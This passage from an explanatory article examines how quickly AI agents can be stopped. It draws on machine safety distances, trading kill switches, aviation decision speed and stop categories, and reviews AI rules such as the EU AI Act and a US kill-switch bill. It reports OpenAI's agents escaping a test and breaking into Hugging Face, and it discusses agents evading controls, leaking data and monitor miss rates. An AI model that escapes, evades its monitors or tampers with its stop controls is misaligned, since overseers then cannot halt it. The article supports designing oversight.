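| Size of the smallest object the camera detects | 55 mm |
| Total | 973 mm |

At walking speed, a person covers 973 millimetres in about 0.61 seconds, roughly twice the robot's stopping time. The extra distance allows for late or inaccurate detection. Better detection can matter as much as faster braking. If the camera could detect only objects of 70 millimetres or more, it might miss an arm, and the distance would rise to 1,450 millimetres. Doubling the stopping time to 0.6 seconds would increase the distance by almost the same amount, to 1,453 millimetres.

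An engineer could calculate an agent's hold in the same way, by adding time for delayed detection and measurement error to the measured stop latency. But agents' overseers would need many more measurements than machines do. Builders take the highest of ten results as a machine's stopping time, which is reasonable for a brake that takes nearly the same time every time. A person's stopping times vary more, and there is a 60 percent chance that the slowest of ten stops is still faster than the 95th percentile of that person's times.

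### Alerts within five seconds, and a switch for unfinished orders

European trading rules set a time limit for one part of the stop, the alert, which firms' monitoring systems must produce within five seconds of the event. The European Union explains in its parallel rules for stock exchanges and other trading venues that alerts must be as close to instant as technology allows to be effective.

At Knight Capital's average rate of almost 1,500 trades a second, an alert sent at the five-second deadline would have come after about 7,400 trades. The deadline therefore makes sense only together with the limits that block bad orders before they reach the market.

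The rules set no comparable deadline for people. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and begin to fix the problem as soon as possible. But firms must test their emergency contacts, including those for nights and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in time.

Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet been executed. It can't reverse completed trades, so it works only before the commit point. Firms must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others alone. Companies with many agents could label every action with the run that requested it, so that they can cancel one run's pending actions without affecting the others.

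These rules date from 2017, but supervisors are still working out how to apply them. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued guidance in February because national authorities differed in how they supervised areas such as order limits and algorithm testing. The guidance also touches on AI.

### When a late stop is worse than none

Before take-off, airline pilots calculate a decision speed, called V1, from factors such as the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and whether it is wet. V1 is the highest speed at which the crew can take the first step to stop and still halt on the runway. Above it, they normally take off even if an engine has failed, because the aircraft can fly on its remaining engines but would run off the end of the runway if it braked.

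V1 is the speed that marks the last moment at which the crew can stop a take-off. They must have noticed the problem and decided to stop by then, because the remaining time is only enough to slow the aircraft down. They know the speed in advance, so they don't have to work out during the take-off whether it is too late to stop.

Some of an agent's tasks have a similar point, after which stopping does more damage than finishing. Suppose an agent is replacing the password of a database that 12 programs use. It changes the password in the database first and then updates each program. If the overseer stops it after the first step, all 12 programs lose access, whereas a badly chosen password can be replaced later without interrupting them now. An overseer who is too late to prevent the change should usually let the agent finish, unless it is sending the new password to a stranger. Designers can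 mark such points in advance, as pilots do, so that the stop button offers "finish this step, then stop" when the agent reaches one.

Machinery standards distinguish between immediate and controlled stops for the same reason. The stop categories come from IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (sixth edition, 2016, amended 2021). Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of its robots. The last column lists possible, rough equivalents for software agents.

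| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Kill the process and revoke its credentials |
| 1 | It stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Bring the current step to a safe state, then revoke credentials |
| 2 | It stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | Pause the agent but leave its credentials valid |

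Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes an immediate stop as "uncontrolled". Cutting the power is not always the fastest way to stop a machine, because a heavy rotating part may coast for longer than it would with powered braking. A machine that is holding something up may also drop it if it loses power. A description of emergency stops published by the European Commission therefore requires the stop to be as fast as possible and to create no further risks.

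According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, machines may use a category 0 or 1 stop in an emergency, but not category 2. Similarly, pausing an agent that may be dangerous isn't enough if its credentials stay valid, because a forgotten script or another copy of the agent could still use them.

A controlled stop needs its own time limit. The software might allow ten seconds to complete or reverse the current step, then revoke the agent's credentials even if the step is unfinished. The software should do this itself rather than ask the model, since the overseer may be stopping the agent because the model can't be trusted. If an agent is copying private data to a stranger, an immediate stop is better even if it leaves files in disorder.

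The trading rules make a similar distinction. A firm that cancels its open orders may be left with half of a planned trade, for example if it has bought shares but not yet sold the contract that would protect it against a fall in their price. Firms therefore need a plan for managing what they still hold after a shutdown, and must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

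If the agent that takes 2,000 actions a day takes a harmful one once in every 10,000, it does so about once every five days. Anthropic found that Claude Code's two-stage check wrongly flags 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and misses 17 percent of harmful ones. A monitor with those error rates would raise about eight false alarms a day and catch a harmful action about once every six days, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

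Such a monitor can still be worth using. If each harmful action would cause $10,000 of damage and an alarm has a 2 percent chance of being right, the expected loss is about $200 per alarm, so a stop is worthwhile if it costs less than that and comes in time. If the damage would cost only $20 to repair, a stop has to cost less than about 40 cents to be worthwhile.

The response to an alarm can be much less disruptive than a full shutdown. If eight false alarms a day each halt the agent for ten minutes while someone checks and restarts it, the company loses 80 minutes a day. Holding only the suspicious action for 45 seconds each time would cause six minutes of delay. TechTarget recommends matching the response to the fault, from slowing the agent down or suspending one session to stopping it completely. But if an alarm suggests that an agent is evading its controls, waiting for certainty is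 dangerous, and it may be better to risk a false shutdown.

False alarms can also lead people to disable the safeguard. DGUV warns that unnecessary stops give workers an incentive to tamper with a machine's sensors. It recommends fitting the detection zone closely to the dangerous area, so that people don't trigger it while walking past. In its studies, warning areas combined with floor markings helped people avoid triggering the stop by accident. Agent developers can similarly hold only the actions that can cause lasting damage and warn users before a limit takes effect. Otherwise, users may turn the safeguard off. Many of those whose agents damaged files had done so by switching on automatic approval.

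### What the AI rules ask for

Three prominent sets of rules and principles for AI call for the ability to stop a system, but none specifies how soon the stop must take effect.

| | What it asks for | Status | Time limit for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People can interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a safe halt | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
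| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers can restrict or shut down their systems | Bill introduced in July 2026 | None |
| Singapore Consensus | Operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions | Voluntary | None |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", which is closer to a controlled stop than to cutting the power. They must also be able to override or reverse the system's output. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. This implies that a faster system may need a faster stop, but Article 14 contains no method for calculating how fast the stop must be.

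Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An office agent that sends emails would not normally count as high-risk unless someone used it for one of the listed purposes.

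Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American proposal the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). On 6 August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) quoted him urging Congress to pass it this year.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

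The bill's deadlines concern paperwork. A company would have 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider an order. It would also have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. Since the government could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred, an order would come too late to stop the first harmful action and could only limit what followed.

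It is also unclear whether the bill would cover another incident like the one that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. One could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied.

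The bill accounts for the harm that stopping can cause. When writing the detailed rules, the government would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a system down or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which researchers, companies and government bodies drew up, has a broader interruptibility principle, under which people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. No system can meet this standard literally, because nobody can reverse an email that a stranger has read. The principle makes more sense as a design goal that places the shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary.

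A single legal time limit for stopping an agent would be hard to choose. A limit of thirty seconds would be too long for an agent that deletes a database in nine, and needlessly strict for one whose deletions stay recoverable for a month. ISO 13855 offers a better model because it requires a calculated safety distance instead of a fixed one. A rule for agents could require operators to measure how long a stop takes, including the time people take, and to show that they delay irreversible actions for longer than that.
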